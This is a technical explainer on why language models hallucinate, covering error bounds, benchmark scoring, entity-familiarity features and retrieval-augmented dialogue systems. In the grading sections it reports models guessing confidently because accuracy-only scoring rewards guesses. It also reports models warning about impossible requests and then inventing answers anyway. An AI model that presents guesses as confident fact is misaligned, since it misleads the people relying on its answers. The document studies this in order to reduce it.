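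Suppose a person's birthday is missing from the training text and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, of which one is valid and 364 are false. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all, including the right one. The judge's error rate is one half and $\delta$ is zero, so by the formula the model's error rate is at least $1-1/364$, or 99.7%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

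A model could avoid such errors by always writing "I don't know", which counts as valid. But it would imitate human text badly, since people who write about birthdays usually state them, so its $\delta$ would be large. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because when a model gives a group of texts too much or too little probability, rescaling that probability can lower the training loss.

### Facts that appear only once

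A second result estimates how many facts are missing in this way. It uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of items that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose that a training collection contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then about 20% of any further birthday statements should be about people whose birthdays the collection lacks. The model can only guess at those, so Kalai and colleagues expect it to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, mainly those it never saw.

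For $N$ training examples, of which a share $\text{sr}$ are one-offs, the full bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday. With a one-off share of 20% and perfect calibration, the bound is 18.9% for a billion examples but only 7.7% for a million, so the simple rule works only for a very large collection.

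The bound also depends on strong assumptions: the training text contains no errors, each fact has a single wording, the facts are arbitrary (so nothing else about a person hints at the answer), and people ask about each person as often as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues argue that relaxing some of these assumptions, for example by allowing errors in the training text, would raise the error rate.

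Calibration matters most because it limits the result to pretrained models. Later training can break calibration, and a system that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable.

The bound also doesn't explain every error. Authors, publishers and libraries mention most published works many times, so few references should appear only once in the training data, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles. The strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts in the test but still failed to recall many of them, so missing facts cannot explain those failures.

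### How grading rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to reduce such errors, and compare versions on standard tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If the model has a chance $c$ of being right, answering earns $c$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday raises the expected score.

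Now let each wrong answer cost $t/(1-t)$ points, for some threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. The expected score from answering becomes:

$$c-(1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{c-t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only if $c$ is greater than $t$. At $t=0.75$, an error costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points:

| Chance of being right | Expected score without a penalty | Expected score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 |
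| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real chats from 1 to 10. Under its guidelines, "I don't know" might get a 3 or 4, while a fair reply that contains hallucinations might get a 5 or 6.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, shows how this can distort a comparison. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini is the better model by accuracy, but if one point were deducted for each error, GPT-5-mini would lead with −4.8 points per hundred questions against −56.2. When told in the prompt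 that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini declined just 1.5% of the questions and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

Accuracy scores can also make methods for reducing hallucination look harmful. Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but with one point deducted for each wrong answer, its score rose from 5 to 28 per hundred questions. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern, so a developer who went by accuracy alone would have rejected the method for all four models.

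### Objections to the grading argument

These comparisons show that a scoring rule can change which model looks best, but not that scoring rules made the models hallucinate. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models under different rules and compare their errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concedes that "evaluations themselves do not directly cause hallucinations" and claims only that they encourage guessing.

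Grading is not the only cause. BlenderBot learned by imitating human conversation, with no reward for exam answers, and still described a Polish AI researcher as an Italian football player. Pretraining seems to be enough to produce confident errors, and grading is better suited to explain why later training has not removed them.

Stating the penalty for errors does not solve the problem either. When Kalai and colleagues told the same four leading models the penalty, the models abstained more as it rose. But without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. If they are right, better incentives will help only if a model can also estimate its chance of being correct.

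There are also practical objections. People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, and a score that records only right, wrong or abstained cannot account for a careful hedge. A search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than admitting ignorance whenever the search finds nothing useful.

### Familiar names and missing facts

To abstain at the right time, a model needs some internal sign that it lacks a fact. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a sign in Google's open Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

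They asked each model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. To look inside, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x\approx b+\sum_j a_j d_j$$

Each direction $d_j$ is a feature, $a_j$ is how active it is, and $b$ is a constant. The researchers calculated how often each feature was active on known entities and on unknown ones. They then looked for features that separated the two groups for all four types of entity, and found the best ones in the middle layers. One was active on known names such as "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another on unknown names such as "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*.

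Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect behaviour by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's vector at the name and at the end of the question. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they removed that direction from the weights, it declined far fewer. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The features came from the model before chat training, which suggests that chat training used a distinction already present in the model.

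The added vectors were about twice as long as the model's own, and the effects were weaker in the larger models, so the features are probably only part of the mechanism. They also track whether a name is familiar, which is not the same as whether the model has the requested fact.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced an error in their model Claude 3.5 Haiku to this difference. They found a group of "can't answer" features that is active by default when a user asks something. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress this group. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the name was unfamiliar, so the "can't answer" features stayed active and the model apologised instead of answering. For Michael Jordan, the familiarity features suppressed them and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the familiarity features for Batkin,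 the model named a seemingly random sport.

The researchers then asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Some of the familiarity features were active, though less than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model replied without any intervention that it could not confidently name a paper.

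The Karpathy answer resembles GPT-3's claims about Kyunghyun Cho, which credited him with other researchers' inventions. Familiarity with a name may explain why a model answers, and overlap between stored entities may explain which person's fact it gives. If so, the riskiest names are those that appeared in training often enough for the model to recognise them but not often enough for it to recall the facts. The evidence for this mechanism comes from a handful of prompts, and not every intervention worked. For example, activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

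*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post about a small follow-up in several languages, reports a similar case. In Arabic, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, but steering its familiarity features still worked. Recognizing the name apparently did not require knowing the right fact.

### Tests on newer models

The familiarity signal also appears in newer models, but many of them do not use it to decline to answer. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested twelve models from four families on 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented names. In every family, a simple classifier could distinguish real names from invented ones by reading the model's internal vector at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

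Yet among the models whose answers Brzezinka examined, only Google's Gemma-4-12B tended to decline questions about unknown names. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B answered confidently throughout, although only 16% of its answers were right even for the most popular tenth of the names. Brzezinka could raise Gemma-4-12B's refusal rate on well-known names from 24% to 100%, and lower it on unknown ones from 73% to zero, by moving the model's internal vector along a single familiarity direction. A model can therefore contain the familiarity signal without having learned to use it to determine whether to answer.

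Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, reach a similar conclusion from a different kind of question. They gave ten models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, questions that have no definite answer and questions whose supplied text lacked the information needed. Just before the first word of the reply, they compared the score of the likeliest word for starting an answer with that of the likeliest word for starting an admission of ignorance:

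$$\Delta=z_{\text{answer}}-z_{\text{abstain}}$$

If $\Delta$ is positive, the model leans towards answering. The sign of $\Delta$ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, $\Delta$ was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time, so it helped distinguish the two. But it was still zero or above for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

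Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of each network that determine $\Delta$. The parts that favour answering act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. A small classifier that took these parts directly as input was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the sign of $\Delta$ at deciding whether to answer. The researchers call this a failure of control, not of knowledge. That description fits questions with no answer, but a question about a footballer's birthplace has one, and the model may lack that fact as well as the control.

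### How confident chatbots sound

A chatbot can also give its best guess and say that it is unsure. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, tested whether BlenderBot's wording matched its accuracy. They asked the 2.7-billion-parameter version trivia questions, which it had to answer from what it had stored in its parameters. Three people labelled each answer for correctness and for confidence, which ranged from admitting ignorance, through expressing doubt, to answering confidently.

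BlenderBot answered 4.8% of the questions correctly, but it sounded confident on about 29% of them. When it sounded confident, it was right about one time in seven. Its settings made this worse by requiring at least 20 tokens per reply, which ruled out a plain "I don't know". Roller and colleagues had used that minimum in the version that people found most engaging.

Mielke and colleagues then trained a second network, a calibrator, to predict from BlenderBot's internal vectors whether an answer was right. They also trained BlenderBot to rephrase its answers with more or less confidence. In the combined system, the chatbot spoke confidently only if the calibrator put the chance of a right answer above 37.5%. Asked what type of animal a frogmouth is, the original had confidently described a freshwater creature. The new version replied that it was not sure but thought it was a freshwater fish.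 (It is a bird.) On 3,793 test questions, the two versions compared as follows:

| | Original BlenderBot | With the calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answers | 1,062 | 72 |
| Share of confident answers that were right | 13.7% | 38.9% |
| Share of all answers that were right | 4.8% | 5.1% |

The new version gave confident answers much less often than the original, and its confidence was a better guide to accuracy, though most of its confident answers were still wrong. It gave 28 answers that were both confident and right, compared with about 145 from the original.

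The calibrator's success is also weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. A separate language model given only the text of the question and answer predicted correctness almost as well, so the calibrator may have learned mostly which kinds of question are hard for BlenderBot.

Newer models differ widely in how they respond when they don't know the answer. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked several models about names of varying obscurity. Some often declined to answer, while a group of "fluent hallucinators" always produced a confident-looking biography. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) found that training can change this. A model trained on answers adjusted to its existing knowledge was better at declining questions that involved invented concepts or false premises. It also declined ordinary factual questions more often than the other models in the study, a drawback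 similar to BlenderBot's loss of confident answers.

Some models warn that a request has a problem and then make up an answer anyway. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models programming requests that were impossible to fulfil, for example because they relied on something that does not exist. In the two oldest models, only 4% of the hallucinated replies included a warning that something was wrong, compared with 29% in the three models that hallucinated least. Across all 17, warnings tended to be more common in models that hallucinated less, though the evidence was weak (correlation −0.46, p = 0.06).

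## How does a chatbot look up Wikipedia and answer from it?

A chatbot that cannot detect whether it has memorized a fact can still get it right if the fact is in its input text. A retrieval-augmented chatbot has two main parts. The retriever picks Wikipedia passages relevant to the conversation so far, and the generator, a language model, writes the reply from the conversation and those passages. Researchers first built such systems to answer single questions, and Shuster and colleagues adapted them to conversation in 2021.

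Suppose a user writes "Tell me about Michael Jordan". The best-known Michael Jordan is the basketball player, born in 1963. Another is a computer scientist, born in 1956, who is prominent in machine learning. The system has to find passages about a Michael Jordan among millions of others, compare them, and write a sentence or two. It can confuse the two men at any stage.

### Turning Wikipedia into vectors

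Most of the work happens before anyone starts to chat. Shuster and colleagues used the method described in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020). For that paper, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues took a copy of the English Wikipedia from December 2018 and removed tables, lists, infoboxes (the panels of key facts beside many articles) and disambiguation pages, which list the people and things that share a name. They cut the remaining text into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words and put the article's title in front of each one. The title is important in biographies, because a passage from the middle of one may refer to its subject only as "he".

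A network called BERT, which represents text but does not write it, then turns each passage into a vector of 768 numbers. A second BERT network, with its own weights, does the same for the user's question. The score of passage $p$ for question $q$ is the dot product of the two vectors:

$$\text{sim}(q,p)=E_Q(q)^\top E_P(p)$$

Here $E_Q$ is the question encoder and $E_P$ the passage encoder. The retriever fetches the passages with the highest scores.

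The encoders process the question and the passage separately. A single network that read both together could compare them word by word and judge the match better, but it would have to run 21 million times for every question. With separate encoders, the system computes the passage vectors only once. Karpukhin and colleagues did this in about 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors, then spent another 8.5 hours building an index, a data structure for finding large dot products quickly. Their server could then process 995 questions per second and return 100 passages for each.

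To make the dot product a useful score, training has to give a question and its right passage similar vectors. For a question with one right passage $p^+$ and $n$ wrong ones $p^-_1,\dots,p^-_n$, the training procedure reduces this loss:

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}+\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\text{sim}(q,p^-_j)}}$$

The loss is close to zero when the right passage scores far above all the wrong ones. Karpukhin and colleagues trained on 128 questions at a time, and for each question they used the right passages for the other 127 as wrong passages. They then added harder wrong passages, which shared many words with the question but did not contain its answer. This raised the share of questions in one test set whose answer appeared in the five highest-scoring passages from 55.8% to 65.8%. The harder passages probably include many about similar people and works, so they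 would teach the encoders to distinguish subjects that a model tends to confuse when it answers from memory.

The older alternative is keyword search. A standard formula called BM25 scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrieval, which searches with learned vectors, found the answer in its top 20 passages for 78.4% of questions that people had typed into Google, compared with 59.1% for BM25. It can match a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* to a passage that describes Sauron as a villain. But BM25 did better on a test set where people had written the questions while looking at the passage and so reused its words. Karpukhin and colleagues observe that keyword search is more sensitive to rare, distinctive words. Given an unusual surname, for example, a dense retriever may find the right subject area but the wrong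 person.

Many systems add a second, more careful comparison, called re-ranking. The retriever first reduces 21 million passages to a few dozen, few enough for a slower network to score each one again. Shuster and colleagues used a Poly-encoder, which summarises the conversation as several vectors and combines them differently for each candidate passage. The final score is a weighted average of the old score and the new one. In their tests on Wizard of Wikipedia, re-ranking only slightly raised the share of cases in which the top passage contained the sentence the human wizard had chosen, from 28.1% to 29.3%.

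### Combining several passages

The name "retrieval-augmented generation" (RAG) comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They turned the retriever's scores into weights. For input $x$ and passage $z$, the weight is:

$$p_\eta(z\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(\mathbf d(z)^\top \mathbf q(x)\big)$$

The passage encoder produces the vector $\mathbf d(z)$, the query encoder produces $\mathbf q(x)$, and $\eta$ is the retriever's parameters. The system keeps only the top few passages, five or ten during training. Because the weights depend exponentially on the scores, a small difference in score can produce a large difference in weight. If one of two passages scores 0.85 higher than the other, their weights are 0.7 and 0.3.

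The generator was BART, the model from the conversation about Thierry Henry. The system joins each passage to the input, so with five passages BART has five texts to work from, and each leads to different probabilities for the next word. Lewis and colleagues combined these probabilities in two ways. RAG-Sequence scores a complete reply with one passage at a time and then takes the weighted average:

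$$p_{\text{Sequence}}(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z}p_\eta(z\mid x)\prod_{i}p_\theta(y_i\mid x,z,y_{<i})$$

RAG-Token takes the weighted average for every token before it goes on to the next:

$$p_{\text{Token}}(y\mid x)\approx\prod_{i}\sum_{z}p_\eta(z\mid x)\,p_\theta(y_i\mid x,z,y_{<i})$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the reply, $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $\theta$ stands for BART's parameters. The formulas differ only in the order of the sum and the product.

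The two versions also write their replies differently. RAG-Token can write one token at a time, like any language model. RAG-Sequence scores only whole replies, so BART first writes candidate replies from each passage separately. The system then scores every candidate with every passage and picks the candidate with the highest weighted total.

Lewis and colleagues trained the generator and the query encoder together on pairs of inputs and target outputs. They left the passage encoder fixed, since any change to it would have meant encoding all 21 million passages again. Nobody told the system which passage was the right one for an input. It can learn this from the outputs alone, because the retrieval weights are part of the formula for the probability of the target. For RAG-Sequence, the slope of $\log p(y\mid x)$ with respect to a passage's score works out as:

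$$p(z\mid x,y)-p_\eta(z\mid x)$$

The first term is the passage's weight after the target output is known, and the second is its weight before. Training therefore raises the score of any passage that made the target more likely than the other passages did. In one question-answering test, RAG-Sequence answered 44.0% of questions correctly when the query encoder was trained this way and 41.2% when it was kept fixed.

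### Two men called Michael Jordan

A small calculation shows why the order of the sum and the product matters. Suppose that the retriever returns one passage about the basketball player, with weight 0.7, and one about the computer scientist, with weight 0.3. The reply needs a birth year and a job. With either passage, the generator gives that man's own year a probability of 0.9 and the other man's year 0.05, and it does the same for the jobs. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

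One mixed reply says that Michael Jordan was born in 1963 and is a computer scientist. Its probability is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 with the player's passage and 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 with the scientist's. RAG-Sequence averages the two and gets 0.045.

RAG-Token averages each fact separately:

$$\text{1963:}\quad 0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.05=0.645$$

$$\text{computer scientist:}\quad 0.7\times0.05+0.3\times0.9=0.305$$

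The product is about 0.197, more than four times as high. The same arithmetic gives the probabilities of all four replies:

| Reply | RAG-Sequence | RAG-Token |
|---|---|---|
| Player's year, player's job | 0.568 | 0.416 |
| Scientist's year, scientist's job | 0.245 | 0.093 |
| Player's year, scientist's job | 0.045 | 0.197 |
| Scientist's year, player's job | 0.045 | 0.197 |

Under RAG-Token, the two mixed replies have a combined probability of 39%, and each is about twice as likely as the correct description of the scientist. Both passages are accurate and the generator processes each of them well, so the error comes only from combining them. The mixed replies describe a man who does not exist, which can also happen when a model answers from memory and the facts about two similar people overlap.

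This happens because RAG-Token uses the same passage weights for every word. Once the reply contains "1963", it is almost certainly about the player, so the scientist's passage should count for less. RAG-Sequence's formula has this effect. Given the year 1963, it implies a weight of 0.63/0.645, or 98%, for the player's passage, which gives "computer scientist" a probability of only 7%. RAG-Token still gives the scientist's passage a weight of 30%, so "computer scientist" has a probability of 30.5%.

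In this example, a system that always picked the most likely word would still describe the player correctly. That can change if one passage is less informative. Suppose the player's passage is about his childhood, and the generator therefore gives "basketball player" a probability of only 0.4 when using that passage. RAG-Token then gives "basketball player" 0.295 and "computer scientist" 0.305, so the most likely reply combines the player's year with the scientist's job. RAG-Sequence still gives the highest probability, 0.253, to the player's own year and job, and gives the mixed reply 0.045.

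The example leaves out some protection that a real generator has against mixing facts from different passages. The generator takes into account the year it has just written, so a passage about a man born in 1956 may fit badly with a sentence that already contains 1963. How much this helps depends on what the generator has learned, because RAG-Token's formula does not require the facts to come from the same passage.

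Mixing passages can also be useful. Lewis and colleagues had RAG-Token write clues for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in which contestants have to name the subject of a clue. For "Hemingway", the system retrieved five passages. One mentioned *A Farewell to Arms* and another *The Sun Also Rises*, and the clue named both novels. Each passage had the most influence as the generator began the title mentioned in it. After the first word of a title, the passages' weights evened out, apparently because BART could complete the title from memory. Combining the passages did no harm because both were about the same man, but RAG-Token has no way to distinguish this case from that of the two Jordans.

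The dialogue experiments agree with this account, though they do not prove it. Human judges found false statements in more of RAG-Token's replies than of RAG-Sequence's (17.0% against 9.6%). Shuster and colleagues also measured Knowledge F1, the word overlap between a reply and the Wikipedia text that the human speaker had used. If $P$ is the share of the reply's words that occur in that text and $R$ is the share of the text's words that occur in the reply, the score is:

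$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

With RAG-Token, Knowledge F1 (multiplied by 100) fell from 27.6 to 23.9 when the number of passages rose from 1 to 50, while with RAG-Sequence it stayed at about 27.8. More passages mention more people, places and works, which RAG-Token can mix up because it averages across passages at each word. They also add more irrelevant text, so some of the fall may have nothing to do with similar entities.

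### Reading all the passages together

Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, avoid averaging altogether. Their method, Fusion-in-Decoder, uses a generator with two halves. The encoder turns text into vectors, one per token, and the decoder writes the answer while drawing on those vectors. The encoder processes each passage separately, together with its title and the question. The system then joins the results into one long list, and the decoder can draw on all of it for every word:

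$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_i p_\theta(y_i\mid x,z_1,\dots,z_K,y_{<i})$$

This formula has no retrieval weights. The decoder computes new attention weights for each word, which determine how much each part of each passage contributes. After writing "1963", it could give most of the weight to the player's passage. But it has to learn to do this, because the formula also allows it to take the year from one passage and the job from another.

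Separate encoding also saves computation. In a transformer's encoder, every token exchanges information with every other token in the same text, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. One text made of 100 passages would have 100 times as many pairs as 100 separate texts. Izacard and Grave could therefore use 100 passages per question, and accuracy rose by 3.5% on one dataset and 6% on another when they went from 10 passages to 100. A version with 770 million parameters and plain keyword search answered 44.1% of the Google questions correctly, compared with 36.6% for a closed-book model with 11 billion parameters.

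Fusion-in-Decoder was less suited to conversation as it stood. Because the formula contains no retrieval weights, training the generator does not improve the retriever. Shuster and colleagues therefore trained a retriever inside a RAG system first and then used it with Fusion-in-Decoder, a combination they call FiD-RAG. This raised Knowledge F1 from 22.5 to 30.0 on topics that also occurred in training, and from 20.5 to 27.5 on new ones. The systems differ in which parts learn:

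| System | Passage encoder | Query encoder | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token | fixed | trained with the generator | trained |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | fixed | fixed | trained |
| FiD-RAG | fixed | trained earlier in a RAG system, then fixed | trained |

In every case, the passage encoder keeps what it learned from question answering.

The benefit of many passages did not carry over to conversation either. FiD-RAG's Knowledge F1 on familiar topics fell from 27.7 with 5 passages to 15.9 with 100. A factual question usually has one answer, which several passages may repeat, so more passages can make it easier to find. But a remark about a footballer has many possible replies, and extra passages may lead the generator away from the text the human used, which can lower the score without making the reply worse.

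### What conversation adds

Unlike most quiz questions, a line from a conversation often lacks information that a search needs. Shuster and colleagues print a Wizard of Wikipedia conversation about Elvis Presley in which one speaker mentions plans to visit Graceland. The other wants to see the house too and asks about a favourite song without naming the singer. Because the question asks for an opinion, the retriever has to find material for a good reply rather than a missing fact. If the conversation later moves on to Memphis or guitars, the earlier turns lead the search to the wrong articles.

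A retriever trained on quiz questions performs poorly at this. Before any training on dialogue, the one that Shuster and colleagues used ranked the passage with the wizard's chosen sentence first in only 5.8% of cases. After training as part of a RAG system, it did so in 28.1%. These figures are low partly because several passages may support a good reply, but only the one the wizard chose counted as correct.

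Shuster and colleagues also tested how much of the conversation the retriever needs. Some versions searched with the last turn alone and others with the whole dialogue context:

| System and search text | Knowledge F1, familiar topics | Knowledge F1, new topics |
|---|---|---|
| RAG-Sequence, last turn | 23.3 | 21.4 |
| RAG-Sequence, whole context | 27.9 | 24.6 |
| RAG-Token, last turn | 22.3 | 21.0 |
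| RAG-Token, whole context | 26.0 | 22.7 |

Searching with only the last turn gave worse results in every comparison. BART without retrieval scored 17.7 on the familiar topics, so the shorter search text removed nearly half of RAG-Sequence's gain from retrieval. Earlier turns can also help distinguish people with the same name. If the user had been discussing machine learning before asking about Michael Jordan, a search based only on the last turn would lack the context that points to the scientist.

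A single vector for a long conversation has the opposite weakness, because it can blur several subjects together or stay stuck on an old one. RAG-Turn, another system from the same experiments, searches separately for different turns. In the variant called Doc-Then-Turn, the system averages over the passages found for each turn and then adds up the results across turns, for every token of the reply:

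$$p(y\mid \mathcal X)\;\propto\;\prod_i\sum_{x_t\in\mathcal X}\;\sum_{z\in Z_t}p_\eta(z\mid x_t)\,p_\theta(y_i\mid x_t,z,y_{<i})$$

$\mathcal X$ is the set of turns, and $Z_t$ is the set of passages found for turn $x_t$. In a second variant, Doc-Only, the system writes a candidate reply for each turn from that turn's passages, then scores the candidates again and keeps the best. Two other variants pool the passages from all the turns and apply the ordinary RAG-Token or RAG-Sequence formula to them. To limit the work in long conversations, Shuster and colleagues treated only the most recent turn or turns separately and merged all earlier turns into one block.

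With the last turn separate, Doc-Then-Turn reached a Knowledge F1 of 28.0 on familiar topics, about the same as RAG-Sequence. Its replies shared more words with the human wizards' replies than RAG-Sequence's did (22.2 against 21.5 on the same kind of scale). Doc-Only had the highest word overlap of the three, at 23.1, but a lower Knowledge F1, at 26.8. Searching by turn gave a somewhat better balance between using the source and sounding like a person, without a clear gain in knowledge. Both variants still average passages word by word within a turn, so they could still mix up passages about two different Michael Jordans found for the same turn.

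### Writing a search query

Newer systems often have a language model write a search query from the conversation. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 110 conversations between people and a retrieval system, about a quarter of them based on Wikipedia. In the paper's example, a user asks who runs Apple and then types "its address?". The language model rewrites this as "What is the address of Apple Inc?", which a search engine can handle.

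In tests by Katsis and colleagues, retrievers did worse when given the full conversation than when given only the last turn, often because they kept returning the same passages. Shuster and colleagues' results on Wizard of Wikipedia seem to contradict this, but their retrievers had been trained on whole conversations, while Katsis and colleagues used standard retrievers without further training. A retriever probably has to learn which parts of a conversation matter before the extra text can help.

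Rewriting the last turn did better than either. With a standard dense retriever, the share of relevant passages among the top five rose from 30% to 37%. With Elser, a commercial retriever that expands keyword search with learned terms, the share rose from 49% to 52%. The test may favour Elser, because people had used it to create the conversations.

Later questions in a conversation remained hard even with rewriting. Elser found 89% of the relevant passages for opening questions and 47% for later ones. Unresolved pronouns explain little of this drop, because Elser found only 48% of the passages for later questions that made sense on their own, compared with 42% for those that did not.

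Rewriting matters more when conversations change subject often. TopiOCQA is a collection of 3,920 conversations that average 13 turns and four Wikipedia articles each, according to *A Survey of the State-of-the-Art in Conversational Question Answering Systems* (2025). In *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search*, Coelho, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to train a 4-billion-parameter model to search several times per turn. Keyword search on the user's exact words, such as "when was it released?", returned the right passage in the top ten results 4.0% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the trained model's queries.

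At each step, the model reads the results so far and chooses what to do next. It can write a self-contained question, try other search words, draft a short passage that might answer the question and search for text like it, or stop. Coelho and colleagues rewarded the model only for how high the right passage ranked in the final results. It learned to always start with a self-contained question and usually finish with a drafted passage.

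A drafted passage may contain invented facts, but the system uses it to find real text that resembles it. The drafts worked best when the model had real results to build on. When Coelho and colleagues replaced those results with passages for an unrelated question, a score for ranking the right passage in the top three fell from 40.6 to 25.3. The extra searches found the right passage 59.6% of the time, the same as the best earlier method, which rewrites once, but they placed it higher in the list. They also took time, since the model used all five permitted searches in 93% of the TopiOCQA cases.

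Shuster and colleagues had tried a simpler version of this idea. Their system wrote a reply, searched again with that reply as the query, and then wrote a final reply. In the better of two variants, Knowledge F1 rose from 26.0 to 26.9 on familiar topics.

Systems from 2026 combine several of these steps. In a shared task based on the MTRAG conversations, *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes an entry that rewrites the user's last message using the full conversation history, retrieves passages, has a language model re-rank them, and writes the answer from the best ones. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes another entry, which searched with the user's own words and a GPT-5.2 rewrite joined into one query. This worked better than either part alone, perhaps because a rewrite can lose an important word from the original.

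Consumer assistants work in a similar way. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT typically rewrites a request into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT can decide whether a question needs a search, and that it uses the results to write an answer with links. ChatGPT searches the web, so Wikipedia is only one possible source.

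Such systems usually put the search results straight into the prompt. In the MTRAG tests, for example, each language model received the question, the earlier turns, up to five passages and a set of instructions as one text. The model needs no special training or formula with retrieval weights to combine the passages. Like Fusion-in-Decoder, it can draw on every passage for every word it writes, but it can also relate the passages to each other as it reads them. It may still confuse two namesakes if it misreads the passages.

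### Why a passage helps with similar entities

When a model answers from memory, the cues for the two Michael Jordans may overlap, and the model can give the facts that were more common in its training text. A passage about the scientist puts "1956" in the text the model reads, next to words such as "machine learning" that apply to him and not to the player, so the model can copy the year. How often the training text mentioned each man also matters less, because if both passages are present, the model can read either birth year equally easily.

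In the exchange about Thierry Henry, BART alone got his birth year and country wrong. With retrieved passages, the RAG-Token version of BART correctly replied that he was born in 1977 and is a French football coach and former player.

Lewis and colleagues tested more directly whether a system takes its facts from the passages. They asked who held 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and gave the same trained system a copy of Wikipedia from one date or the other:

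| Copy of Wikipedia | Named the 2016 leader | Named the 2018 leader |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The weights were the same in both conditions, so the passages must have caused the change. Two leaders who held the same office are similar entities, and the system mostly named the one in the text.

The system still answers partly from memory. In a question-answering test, it was right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. Relying on memory could also put a wrong fact into a reply. In the calculation with the two Jordans, the probability of 0.05 for the other man's facts allows for such errors.

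The retriever can also confuse similar entities, because it too compares vectors, and passages about two people with the same name and similar careers are likely to have similar vectors. Lewis and colleagues found that keyword search did slightly better than their dense retriever at checking factual claims, perhaps because such claims centre on named entities. A more specific query can help. Adding "machine learning" to "Michael Jordan" distinguishes the researcher from the basketball player, and a model that has read the whole conversation can add those words before the search begins.

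## How much did retrieval reduce false statements in the first dialogue experiments?

In 2021, Shuster and colleagues tested whether chatbots use the text they retrieve by comparing the language model BART on its own with several systems that added retrieval to it. On topics absent from the training conversations, annotators found something false in 68.2% of replies from BART alone and 7.9% of replies from FiD-RAG, the best of the retrieval systems.

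### What the annotators found

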